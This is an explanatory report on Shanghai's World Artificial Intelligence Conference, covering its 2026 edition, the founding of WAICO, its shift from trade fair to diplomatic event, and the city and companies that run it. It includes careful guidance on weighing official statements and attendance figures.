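# The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and China's AI diplomacy

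## What is the World AI Conference?

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018. Several national ministries and the city government founded it to bring AI companies, researchers and developers together, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. It is now the Chinese AI industry's largest annual event. The public comes for the trade fair, and there are also well over a hundred forums (panels and lectures), each with its own host. Since 2024, the conference has also included a diplomatic part, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and the official title now includes both names.

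AI governance means the rules and institutions through which governments, companies and international bodies try to steer how people build and use AI. Some of it is law, like the European Union's AI Act, but much of it is not legally binding. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary US framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 that was open to all 193 member states. Governments also meet at the AI summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and moved to Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The WAIC is separate from this series, which already has hosts through 2028, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026).

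### From 16 to 20 July 2026

The ninth edition is a good example because it included everything the conference does, and because Xi Jinping, China's top leader, attended for the first time.

On 16 July, a day before the conference officially opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the other signatories and reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

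The next morning Xi gave the keynote, on building a "just and equitable" system for governing AI. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and Guterres also spoke, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The main forum, later that day, was much more about industry. Its speakers included a vice-mayor, several company heads and Ke Jixin, the vice-minister of industry and information technology, who promised faster work on technical standards and a pilot program for AI ethics reviews. Shen Yichen, who runs the optical computing firm Lightelligence, asked Chinese chip startups to cooperate more closely. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) has the fullest account of the forum.

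By early afternoon on 17 July, the day before the High-Level Meeting, China had also published the Chair's Statement. Its fifteen points cover topics ranging from open-source software to the power supply of computing clusters. The regulatory news service MLex published its summary, *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026), at 14:16 Shanghai time (06:16 GMT). Delegates from around 80 countries and international organizations attended the meeting on 18 July, where Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin repeated Xi's four main points and invited all countries to join WAICO, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026).

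Specialist forums ran alongside these events. Fudan University, in Shanghai, held one on AI governance and sustainable development on the afternoon of 17 July. Tsinghua University, in Beijing, held another on 18 July in partnership with a hub of the UN University. More than 300 people attended, according to *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, hosted a forum whose speakers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. On 19 July it also launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers both the forum and the launch.

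Much of the discussion was about agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Samm Sacks, one of five analysts in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, attended some of the smaller sessions. The questions there included whether agents should have legal status and liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry ID numbers from manufacture to disposal.

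The exhibition covered more than 100,000 square meters and had stands from 1,117 companies. Robots occupied an entire floor. Some took six minutes to make a cup of tea, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*, but other companies brought machines for inspection and factory work.

One was Huawei's, where the company showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links up to 8,192 of its AI chips to work as a single large computer. Huawei builds this way largely because of US export controls. The US government restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, chiefly Nvidia's, and of some of the equipment for making them. It also keeps lists of Chinese firms that American suppliers cannot freely sell to. Training a large model takes thousands of these advanced chips. Practitioners in Shanghai told a contributor to *Reporting Back from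 WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, that Huawei's own chips were roughly two generations behind the leading ones.

The other stand belonged to the startup Moonshot AI. Sacks found it rather bare, but Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and said it would publish them later. Publishing them would make Kimi K3 an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run on their own machines and modify, even if the developer keeps the training data and methods secret. The leading US models are mostly closed, so customers can use them only through a service that the developer controls. Ng and Chan (2026) point out in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that open Chinese models appeal to developing countries partly because they are often cheaper.

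As the conference closed on 20 July, companies and officials signed agreements for 32 AI projects in Shanghai, worth more than 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion). The organizers also announced 20.36 billion yuan in "intended purchases", which are not completed sales.

### Who speaks for whom

When a headline has "the conference" calling for something, the words could come from any of these events, and they differ enormously in weight.

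The WAICO agreement is the most important text from the 2026 conference because governments signed it. Foreign states are not known to have signed any of the others.

Inside China, a leader's speech gives direction to the whole party and government. Rebecca Arcesati, another analyst in the DigiChina collection, notes that Xi's most substantial remarks on AI had previously come from study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, and that outsiders saw only summaries of them. Sacks describes the speeches as guidance that companies will interpret and may profit from following. A speech places no duty on anyone outside China, but China uses it to tell other governments what it wants and what it offers, such as 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years.

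Texts issued in the conference's own name are the easiest to overrate. The Chair's Statement uses phrases like "The Conference noted" and "The Conference recognized", which suggest that the participants agreed to it. But the full text, which the Shanghai news site Jiemian published as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, has no list of countries that endorsed it, and China chaired the conference as host. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026), China released the statement after consultations and "after summing up important views from participating parties". Given the timing, China must have collected most of those views before the High-Level Meeting. "The Conference recognized" is therefore best read as "China, having consulted its guests, recognized". The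 2024 Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance should be read with similar care, since the city's own party secretary announced it, as Concordia AI reported at the time.

Then there are the documents of individual ministries. Three government bodies used the 2026 conference to publish one each. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, goes through them:

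- The National Development and Reform Commission, which does China's economic planning, issued an action plan for developing AI capacity around the world.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued an action plan on the ethical governance of AI.
- The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, issued an initiative on trustworthy agents.

The first two are each the plan of a single Chinese government body. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) presented them as "key outcome documents" of the event in the same paragraph as the WAICO agreement, so a reader could easily think 100 delegations had negotiated them. The plans may still matter a lot, since these bodies regulate the Chinese industry and have money and staff to spend on foreign partners.

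A forum run by a university or a non-profit organization commits only its hosts and speakers, and having an official on the panel does not turn it into policy. Such a forum can still be connected to policy. Fudan used its forum to release an index that rates AI governance from the viewpoint of the Global South (developing countries as a political grouping). In CGTN's *World AI Conference*, a vice president of the university told the state broadcaster that the university's new reports were meant to present the position of China and the Global South.

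A company's stand is advertising, so it is poor evidence of how well a product works, though decent evidence that the product exists and of what the firm would like to sell. With temperatures outside above 100°F, Sacks found that some booths gave cold water to visitors who first scanned a code to follow the company online.

### Safety or security?

Chinese officials at the conference often use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English translators usually have to choose one. In AI debates, "safety" tends to suggest that a system might do harm by accident or slip out of its operators' control, while "security" suggests protection against attackers or the security of the state.

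Translators have not settled on whether to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used "safety" in most places when it translated *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a draft Chinese standard for AI services that generate text and images. A translators' note explains that the Chinese draft's own English title had "security". In CSET's translation of the final version, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the title contains both "Cybersecurity" and "Safety", and the Chinese for each includes *anquan*. The Foreign Ministry's English summary of Xi's keynote also uses both words. In the Chinese text printed by People's Daily (2026), Xi asks how to guarantee *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions. The summary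 has "security" at that point and "safe, secure and controllable" further down.

Chinese and foreign speakers often have different risks in mind when they discuss AI safety. Paul Triolo, who attended the conference and wrote about it for the Asia Society collection, explains that in China *anquan* has more often meant public safety and social stability. Alvin Wang Graylin, in the same collection, heard from contacts close to the regulators that the working definition was security and control of information. A foreign reader who sees "AI safety" in an English version may instead think of loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls this an "imagined convergence", citing a safety pledge that the main Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 and released in both languages. It also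 cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who disagrees and argues that the vague Chinese term has begun to include international concerns, including existential risk. Both are probably right about some documents, so readers need to check which risks a speaker names to know what "safety" means.

### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly every figure about the conference comes from its organizers, often through state media. The figures for 2026 are roughly consistent but imprecise. The Foreign Ministry counted over 3,000 exhibits on 20 July, and China Daily reported 4,486 a day later. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) gives a total of 102 "countries and international organizations", so the number of countries alone is lower. China Daily reported more than 400,000 visitors, while Sixth Tone, itself part of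 a state-owned Shanghai media group, reported 400,000 *visits*, a measure that would count someone who came on all four days four times. Foreign news agencies had no independent count, and Ng and Chan, writing for the Associated Press, attribute the attendance figures to Chinese state media.

Foreign outlets also carry material from the conference's organizers and Chinese state media, which is not really foreign coverage. A Thai newspaper ran *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development*, a report on the opening by the World Artificial Intelligence Conference Committee. An Australian news agency's site carried *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), an article by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in the form of a press release.

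Official summaries of meetings are good evidence for dates, the names of senior guests and what China wanted on the record, but much worse evidence for what the guests thought. For example, the Foreign Ministry's account of the opening ceremony summarizes the four foreign speakers in a single paragraph, saying that they all commended China's contributions and echoed Xi's proposals, though the speeches by Guterres and the prime minister of Thailand presumably differed.

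Few people have written independent accounts of the conference. Of the five analysts in the DigiChina collection, only Sacks describes walking the halls; the others mostly interpret speeches and documents. The Asia Society collection includes three attendees, but much of their best material comes from private conversations with unnamed people, which others cannot check. What they heard also depended on whom they met. Graylin thought that Chinese AI companies treat safety as compliance and give little thought to loss of control. Triolo, who spent time with the research institutes that test models, concluded that China's safety community now deserves to be taken seriously. The most detailed English reporting on the safety forums comes from Concordia AI, which hosts one of them.

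## How did a trade fair become a diplomatic event?

The conference became a diplomatic event mostly by adding diplomacy to the trade fair. The exhibition never shrank to make room for the diplomats, and it was twice as large in 2026 as in 2023. The speakers changed, and so did the Chinese government's use of the occasion. The clearest break came in 2024, when the organizers lengthened the conference's title and a Chinese premier attended for the first time. But international cooperation on AI had been a theme since the first morning in 2018, and even in 2024 there was little sign of a meeting between governments.

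### The 2017 plan and the first edition

In July 2017 the Chinese government published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, its first national strategy devoted to AI. The government wanted AI to be an important new source of growth by 2020 and an integral part of the economy by 2025, and it wanted China to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes the conference as a direct result of this push. Shanghai's government published its own version of the plan within months, and the first conference opened less than a year after that.

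The plan also covered standards and regulation. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* notes that it stressed that AI has both social and technical attributes, which need careful management. Still, the 2018 conference was an industry event with the hosts one would expect. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018) lists the planning, science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, two national academies and the city government, but not the Foreign Ministry.

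Xi did not attend but sent a letter, which Li Qiang, then the party secretary of Shanghai, read aloud at the opening on 17 September 2018. Xi wrote that AI raised new questions in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and that countries needed to deepen their cooperation to deal with them. He also offered exchanges on technology, data sharing and markets.

Li Qiang recalled this letter when he returned as premier in 2024, but calling it the start of China's AI diplomacy probably overstates its importance. In the Chinese version, published in Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018), the last item on Xi's list is *zhengfu zhili* (政府治理), governing by governments, which sounds narrower than the "global AI governance" of the later title. Chinese leaders also send congratulatory letters to many conferences. The letter is good evidence that the theme was present in 2018, but it only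 weakly suggests that anyone was already planning a diplomatic meeting.

Vice-Premier Liu He was the most senior official to speak in person. He called for countries to work together on the ethical and legal questions, but also talked about original research, intellectual property and help for small firms (He, 2018, *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world*).

### Five years of industry events

The best-known moment of the early conferences is the debate between Jack Ma, the chairman of Alibaba, and Elon Musk of Tesla on 29 August 2019. Ma thought machines could never control people and people could never create anything smarter than themselves. Musk replied that people's biggest mistake is assuming they are smart, and predicted AI far more capable than the smartest human. The debate soon moved on to Mars, aliens and falling birth rates. Bloomberg's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) includes the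 main exchanges.

Loss of control over AI came up on a main stage in Shanghai as early as the conference's second edition, but as entertainment, between two businessmen who did not represent any government. The audience was commercial too. Executives from nearly 300 companies attended, including the US firms Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Qualcomm, according to *AI face-off* (Dai, 2019).

The pandemic pushed most of the 2020 edition online. Xinhua's *Shanghai hosts online summit on artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that the organizers expected about 200 guests in person and 3,000 participants online. The heads of two UN agencies, the Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the International Telecommunication Union, spoke by video. Both were Chinese nationals, so their participation is weak evidence of foreign interest. The first part of the UN to get involved was UNIDO, which promotes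 industry in developing countries and whose Shanghai office had taken part in the conference since 2019.

In 2021 the conference's theme was the digital transformation of cities. One of its nearly 100 forums was about governance, and it drew about 1.5 million online views, compared with 73 million for the opening ceremony. These figures come from the organizers' own report on the year, World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021).

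The 2022 edition, in September, was much smaller. Its theme was "Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Multiverse", and Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, gave a speech urging more commercial uses of AI. *The 5th World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Wang, 2022) reports that the head of the industry ministry also spoke by video, largely about the size and growth of the Chinese AI sector.

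### Governance texts before 2024

The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 was not the first text on governance to come out of the conference. There were at least half a dozen before it:

- On 18 September 2018, industry experts and academics presented the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development at a forum on AI safety.
- A day later, a seminar on AI and the rule of law released a second "Shanghai Initiative", on building the legal system of the future. A vice-mayor spoke there, according to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2018).
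- On 2 July 2019, eight weeks before that year's conference, a new expert committee on AI security in Shanghai issued an initiative with eight objectives. At least five of them, such as privacy, fair algorithms and peaceful use, had already been in the first 2018 text.
- On 30 August 2019, the conference's security summit and its Rule of Law Forum together put out a set of legal guidelines.
- The Shanghai Law Society released a "blue book" on AI law around the world at the same Rule of Law Forum, as described in Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Blue book on global AI rule of law released* (2019).
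- In 2021 came a white paper on trustworthy AI, a new edition of the blue book, a license for open data and a plan for social experiments with AI in Shanghai. The organizers list all four as results of the conference without naming who wrote them.
- For 2023 the city announced research results on the ethics of foundation models (large general-purpose models), on risk assessment and on the law of autonomous driving, as well as an initiative on generative AI.

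The known issuers of these texts are forums, expert committees and learned societies. None of the texts came from a national ministry or a group of governments.

*Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) reported that the experts behind the first 2018 initiative wanted risk assessment and oversight of "critical processes like self-improvement and self-replication of machines". People who worry about loss of control still talk about these risks.

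The *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)* are the most detailed. They list risks and legal responses for algorithms, data, intellectual property, jobs and legal liability. They treat AI products as tools that cannot themselves be legally responsible. Under the guidelines, designers, producers, operators and users should share liability according to their degree of fault, hackers are liable for harm they cause, and insurance should cover hazards that nobody could have predicted. The guidelines also warn that "black box" algorithms, which even their developers cannot fully explain, would lead to a loss of control.

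The guidelines were advice for Chinese lawmakers and companies. CSET's translators found the text as an image file embedded in a news article, and noted that it apparently existed only in Chinese and without named authors. People who want to persuade foreign governments don't usually publish that way. In 2024, by contrast, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office had an English text of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) online a day after the conference opened.

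### What changed in 2024

On 4 July 2024 the event opened under its new, longer title. Li Qiang, who had read out Xi's letter six years earlier and was now premier, gave the main speech. The organizers released the Shanghai Declaration the same day. *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (Zhu, 2024), an article on the local news site Shine, described the declaration as "representing China's stance".

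The program also changed. The city's "1+1+2+10+N" plan for 2023 had an opening, a closing, two plenary sessions (one on technology and one on industry), ten themed forums and a number of smaller ones. Officials listed "governance council" last among the conference's four roles. According to China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025), the 2025 program put a high-level meeting on global AI governance right after the opening ceremony and the main forum.

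It is harder to say how much of the 2024 event was an intergovernmental meeting. The "high-level" in its new title normally suggests ministers, and seems to have somewhat overstated the government presence. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) names three foreign guests: the president of Brazil's supreme court, the head of UNIDO and Dilma Rousseff, the former Brazilian president who runs the development bank of the BRICS group of emerging economies. It mentions no ministerial session. China Daily later wrote that delegations from G20 and BRICS countries had attended, along with foreign embassies and consulates, but gave no names or ranks.

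### Why 2024?

The most obvious explanation is the spread of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. This certainly affected the conference. Xinhua (2023) linked the record number of exhibitors in July 2023 to the "frenzy" in the Chinese AI industry since ChatGPT, and that year's program included more than 30 foundation models.

Language models can explain why foreign governments began to care about AI, and so why they might come to Shanghai, but they can't by themselves explain why the conference's format changed in 2024 and not a year earlier. By July 2023 ChatGPT had been out for eight months, and the conference still had its old title and format. Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) named eight hosts for that edition, and the Foreign Ministry was still not one of them. The initiative on generative AI was only one of several research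 results on the program.

Li Qiang's own history doesn't explain the timing either. He opened the conference in 2020 and 2021 as Shanghai's party secretary, so he knew the event and had reason to like it. But he became premier in March 2023 and could have attended that July.

Between the two editions, China acquired an official position to promote. In October 2023 it launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for all countries. The text, which China (2025) later resubmitted to a UN commission, gives equal weight to development and security and calls for open, fair and effective governance mechanisms. China then proposed a resolution on AI capacity building, which the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously. Li cited both in his 2024 speech. The July 2024 conference was the first since the Initiative's launch, and the event gave China a yearly occasion to present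 the Initiative at home. This explanation is the best supported, though it leaves open why China wanted such an initiative at that time.

The summit at Bletchley Park may be part of the answer. It took place on 1 and 2 November 2023, about two weeks after China announced its Initiative. The British government had announced the summit in June, and China may well have wanted its own position on record first. The second summit, in Seoul, took place six weeks before the 2024 conference in Shanghai, where Li called for an international mechanism "with universal participation". His call fits the idea that China wanted an alternative to summits where a Western host picks the guests. This evidence is circumstantial. China took part at Bletchley, and the Foreign Ministry's summary of Li's speech does not mention the summits.

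The Initiative probably explains the timing best, with the language models as a necessary condition. Bletchley may have added some urgency, but confirming this would require a Chinese official's account of the decision.

### The steps up in 2025 and 2026

Li Qiang returned in July 2025 with a Chinese proposal to create a global AI cooperation organization, as Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025) reported. On the same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the English text of a 13-point plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), in the name of the conference. The conference's theme, which had been "Intelligent Connectivity, Generating Future" in 2023, was now "Global Solidarity in the AI Era".

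The organization went from a proposal in a speech to a signed agreement in less than a year, which is fast for an intergovernmental body. Xi then gave the keynote. Over nine editions, China's lead speaker had changed from a vice-premier to the city's party secretary, then to the premier and finally to the top leader, so the speaker's rank rose overall despite a dip in the middle.

Chen Jie, a vice-mayor of Shanghai, called the 2026 edition "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector", according to China Daily, although it was the third High-Level Meeting in a row. The description may just be a host's enthusiasm, but it also fits the record. In 2026, for the first time, governments signed something binding at the conference and several foreign heads of government spoke at the opening.

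Meanwhile, fewer American guests came. Thome points out that Musk, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger had all spoken at earlier conferences, but that no Western technologist or former official of that kind came in 2026.

### The growth in numbers

All figures in the table come from the organizers or Chinese officials. The areas and exhibitor numbers for 2018, 2019 and 2021 are from the organizers' 2021 report. Dashes mark missing figures.

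| Year | Most senior Chinese speaker | Main governance text | Exhibition area (m²) | Exhibitors | Foreign participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Liu He, vice-premier | Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development | 5,000 | 142 | Nearly 40 countries and regions |
| 2019 | – | AI Security and Rule of Law Guidelines | 17,000 | 303 | – |
| 2020 | Li Qiang, Shanghai party secretary | – | Mostly online | – | Heads of two UN agencies, by video |
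| 2021 | Li Qiang, Shanghai party secretary | White paper on trustworthy AI | 40,000 | 324 | 260 foreign guests |
| 2022 | Jin Zhuanglong, head of the industry ministry, by video | – | 15,000 | Over 200 | Side venues on three continents |
| 2023 | – | Initiative on generative AI (announced beforehand) | 50,000 | Over 400 | – |
| 2024 | Li Qiang, premier | Shanghai Declaration | – | – | Delegations from G20 and BRICS countries |
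| 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | Global AI Governance Action Plan | 70,000 | Over 800 | 73 countries and regions, or "more than 30" |
| 2026 | Xi Jinping, president | WAICO agreement | Over 100,000 | 1,117 | 102 countries and international organizations combined |

Because 2022 was a pandemic year, the jump in exhibition area from 2022 to 2023 probably overstates any effect of ChatGPT. The area in 2023 was only a quarter larger than in 2021. It grew faster afterwards, doubling in three years, so the diplomatic turn didn't stop the trade fair from growing.

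The last column is the least reliable, because the organizers count something different almost every year. For 2025, China Daily counted 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions, while Xinhua's *Bridging global intelligence divide* (2025) reports over 1,500 from "more than 30". One of them may have counted only official delegations, but neither explains its number. The 2021 report is more useful because it breaks down its totals. About a fifth of the 1,261 speakers that year were foreign, but only 16 of the 324 exhibitors came from outside mainland China.

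The organizers reported 140,000 people on site in 2021, more than 177,000 by the last afternoon in 2023 (Bu, 2023, *WAIC 2023*), and over 400,000 in 2026. Online views were much higher, rising from more than 250 million in 2020 to 383 million in 2021 and over 3 billion in 2026. Views are easily confused with people. UNIDO's Shanghai office, for example, described the 2020 total as "253 million participants from online and offline".

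The meaning of other figures has also changed between reports. The 2021 report gives 155 as the number of investment projects signed that year. A year later, Wang gave 155 as the total for the first four years, citing the organizers through another outlet.

Accounts differ on the number of editions. The 2026 edition is the ninth only if the online one is counted, as it should be. Reports that say eight years, such as China Daily's *2026 WAIC* (2026), either count the editions before 2026 or subtract 2018 from 2026.

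## Who runs the conference, and what does Shanghai want from it?

Shanghai runs the conference, although nine of its ten official hosts are national bodies. Officials in the city's economy commission organize it, a city-controlled company sells the exhibition stands, and the city's party secretary and mayor receive the guests. The city mostly wants AI companies, investment and skilled people, which is probably the main reason the trade fair kept growing after diplomats began attending.

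### The hosts

The conference was never purely a city project. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the first edition, according to TechNode's *Shanghai announces AI World 2018* (2018). Six hosts are on the published lists for 2018, 2023, 2024 and 2025: the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of industry and of science, the Cyberspace Administration, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai government. The others changed:

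| Host | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese Academy of Engineering | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| China Association for Science and Technology | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry of Education | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission | No | No | No | Yes |
| Total, with the six constant hosts | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

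The newest host supervises the central government's companies, more than 30 of which exhibited in 2025. For 2026, Xinhua's *Shanghai enters "AI moment" with upcoming 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) counted six central ministries and commissions plus four other hosts, again ten in total, so the list probably stayed the same.

Some of the confusion about who hosts the conference comes from miscounting. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts 2024 WAIC to champion AI Innovation, governance, talent attraction* (2024) reports that nine national bodies worked with the city, but officials had named only eight the day before. The writer probably counted the city as one of the nine.

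The most important change was the Foreign Ministry's involvement, which began in 2024. In June 2023, only city and district officials and the chairman of the exhibition company briefed the press. A year later, Sun Xiaobo, a director at the Foreign Ministry, joined them, and the program had a main forum on global governance alongside those on industry and science. At the same briefing, the Shanghai Municipal Government said that Premier Li Qiang had promoted the conference at Davos on 16 January 2024. The national leadership was therefore promoting the event within three months of launching its Global AI Governance Initiative, which fits the idea that the Initiative caused the change.

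Sun returned in 2025 and 2026 as the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs. The ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) summarizes what Sun hoped for in 2026: solidarity, consensus on governance, and help for the Global South with capacity building (training, equipment and advice on AI). The summary doesn't mention companies or investment.

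### The organizers

The city's industry department, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, handles the everyday work. One of its divisions drafts the city's AI development plans and organizes the conference, according to the commission's *Division of Artificial Intelligence Development* (2018).

In July 2018 Chen Mingbo, chairman of the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, spent four days in Silicon Valley and visited Google, Intel, Tesla and other companies. The commission (2018) reported that he invited AI firms to the first conference and promoted major projects for Shanghai on the same trip.

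Planning for each conference starts months ahead. In February 2023 the organizing committee's office reviewed the previous conference, and the exhibition company Donghao Lansheng published an open call for forum hosts, speakers and exhibits, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023). Much of the program therefore depends on who applies.

Donghao Lansheng is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, but a group owned by the city controls it. Its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), covers 58 events, including the Shanghai Marathon, a pet fair and one of China's largest industrial fairs. The company earns money from stands, tickets and sponsorship. It also operates one of the conference's main venues, the Expo exhibition hall, and sells services such as building and transporting stands. Its revenue in 2025 was 1.63 billion yuan (roughly $230 million), of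 which 842 million yuan came from organizing exhibitions and conferences of all kinds.

In July 2024, three weeks after the first edition with "High-Level Meeting" in its title, the company announced a conference subsidiary with 50 million yuan in capital. According to the notice, relayed in Moomoo's *兰生股份:拟5000万元成立实体公司打造人工智能生态服务商*, the new firm aims to be a leading global provider of services to the AI industry. By the subsidiary's first full year, the parent company was describing the conference as a year-round "4+365" platform. It had also opened a Hong Kong subsidiary and held a spin-off event in Singapore, which drew 3,500 visits. The diplomatic upgrade apparently made the conference brand more valuable, and the company quickly used it to expand.

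The subsidiary's customers include forum hosts. In June 2026 the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics budgeted 405,000 yuan (about $60,000) for "forum cooperation and publicity", which included live streaming on the conference app. The expert who reviewed the purchase wrote on the procurement form that no other supplier could provide the service, because the subsidiary is the authorized organizer. This is one case, but it suggests that even a university may have to pay for a full presence on the program.

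Visitors also pay. The show notes to the Sinica podcast *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) mention about 200,000 tickets for 2026, which would fit the official figure of 400,000 visits if ticket holders came twice on average.

The company's annual report also adds another count of the countries and regions represented in 2025: 91, compared with China Daily's 73.

### What the city wants

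Shanghai published its "implementation opinions" on AI in October 2017, three months after the national plan. According to Thome, the aim was to use the city's position in finance, business and innovation to build an AI industry. The city's action plan for 2019–2021 then made the conference one of several "hub-type innovation platforms" that should "organize and gather global innovation resources", which means bringing researchers, companies and money to Shanghai.

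Shanghai's AI industry has grown since 2018, when the city counted 183 AI firms above a minimum size, with a combined "scale" (presumably sales) of 134 billion yuan. It counted 348 firms with a scale of over 380 billion yuan in 2023, and 394 firms with over 637 billion yuan in 2025, up 39.5% from 2024. The number of firms rose by only 13% from 2023 to 2025, so most of the growth in those years came from larger firms or a broader definition.

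The 2025 total looks slightly odd because the Shanghai Municipal Government reported 118 billion yuan for the first quarter, so the other three must have averaged about 173 billion. Seasonal sales and a real boom could explain the increase, but so could a change in what the city counts as AI.

It is also hard to know how much of the growth the conference caused, because AI has boomed all over China. The city's share of the country's AI workforce is weak evidence that Shanghai is only keeping pace with the rest of the country. Officials put that share at nearly a third in 2024, with 250,000 people, and at about a third in both 2025 and 2026, with nearly 300,000.

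The city invests in the industry directly. By 2024 its main AI fund had raised 3.1 billion yuan and put money into 12 smaller funds, including ones run by Sequoia Capital and MiraclePlus. The city said this had drawn 57.2 billion yuan in total investment. By July 2026 Shanghai was also home to a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan and another AI fund of 22.5 billion, according to Xinhua.

The closing ceremony shows the city's priorities most clearly. That day in 2025, officials launched a corporate venture fund of 3 billion yuan and 12 municipal measures to spread the use of AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Nation's AI industry hailed as economic growth driver* (2025). In 2026 the telecom company China Unicom promised to invest over 25 billion yuan in computing infrastructure in Shanghai.

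The 2025 and 2026 conferences each ended with 32 signed projects. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality put the projects' total value at over 45 billion yuan in 2025. In 2026 the total fell to 40.9 billion. Official reports on the 2026 closing included the growth rate for intended purchases, 25%, but not the rate for investment.

Even the purchase figures are unclear. Jiemian's *Shanghai AI conference reports 16.2 billion yuan in prospective deals* (2026) came out before the conference opened. Either buyers and sellers had arranged most of the final 20.36 billion yuan in advance, or officials were repeating the 2025 total of about 16 billion.

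Shanghai also wants to write rules for AI. It was the first provincial-level government in China to issue regulations on developing the AI industry, and it has promoted a "Shanghai Standard" for AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Three authorities issue the guidelines for building Shanghai's AI standards system (2026-2028)* (2026) followed just over a week after the 2026 conference closed.

City leaders have personal reasons to care about the conference. Graylin and colleagues write that the central government judges regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A big AI fair helps with at least the first three. In return, cities offer companies office space, faster logistics, some computing power and, often most valuable, access to the leaders.

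### The city's leaders and institutions

The conference is a good place to provide that access. Its chief host is Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary, who outranks the mayor, as party secretaries do in Chinese cities. Two days before the 2025 conference opened, Chen received the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and other experts, called AI a strategic priority for the city and encouraged them to work together through the conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025).

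The mayor, Gong Zheng, has the more practical role. Three days before the 2026 opening, Gong chaired a city government meeting on the final preparations. According to a machine-translated report on Webull (2026), the meeting concluded that the conference had an important national mission in exchanges with other countries on AI, but that it should also attract strong companies and quickly turn new exhibits into products. At the closing, Gong unveiled a new city institute for robotics and physical AI.

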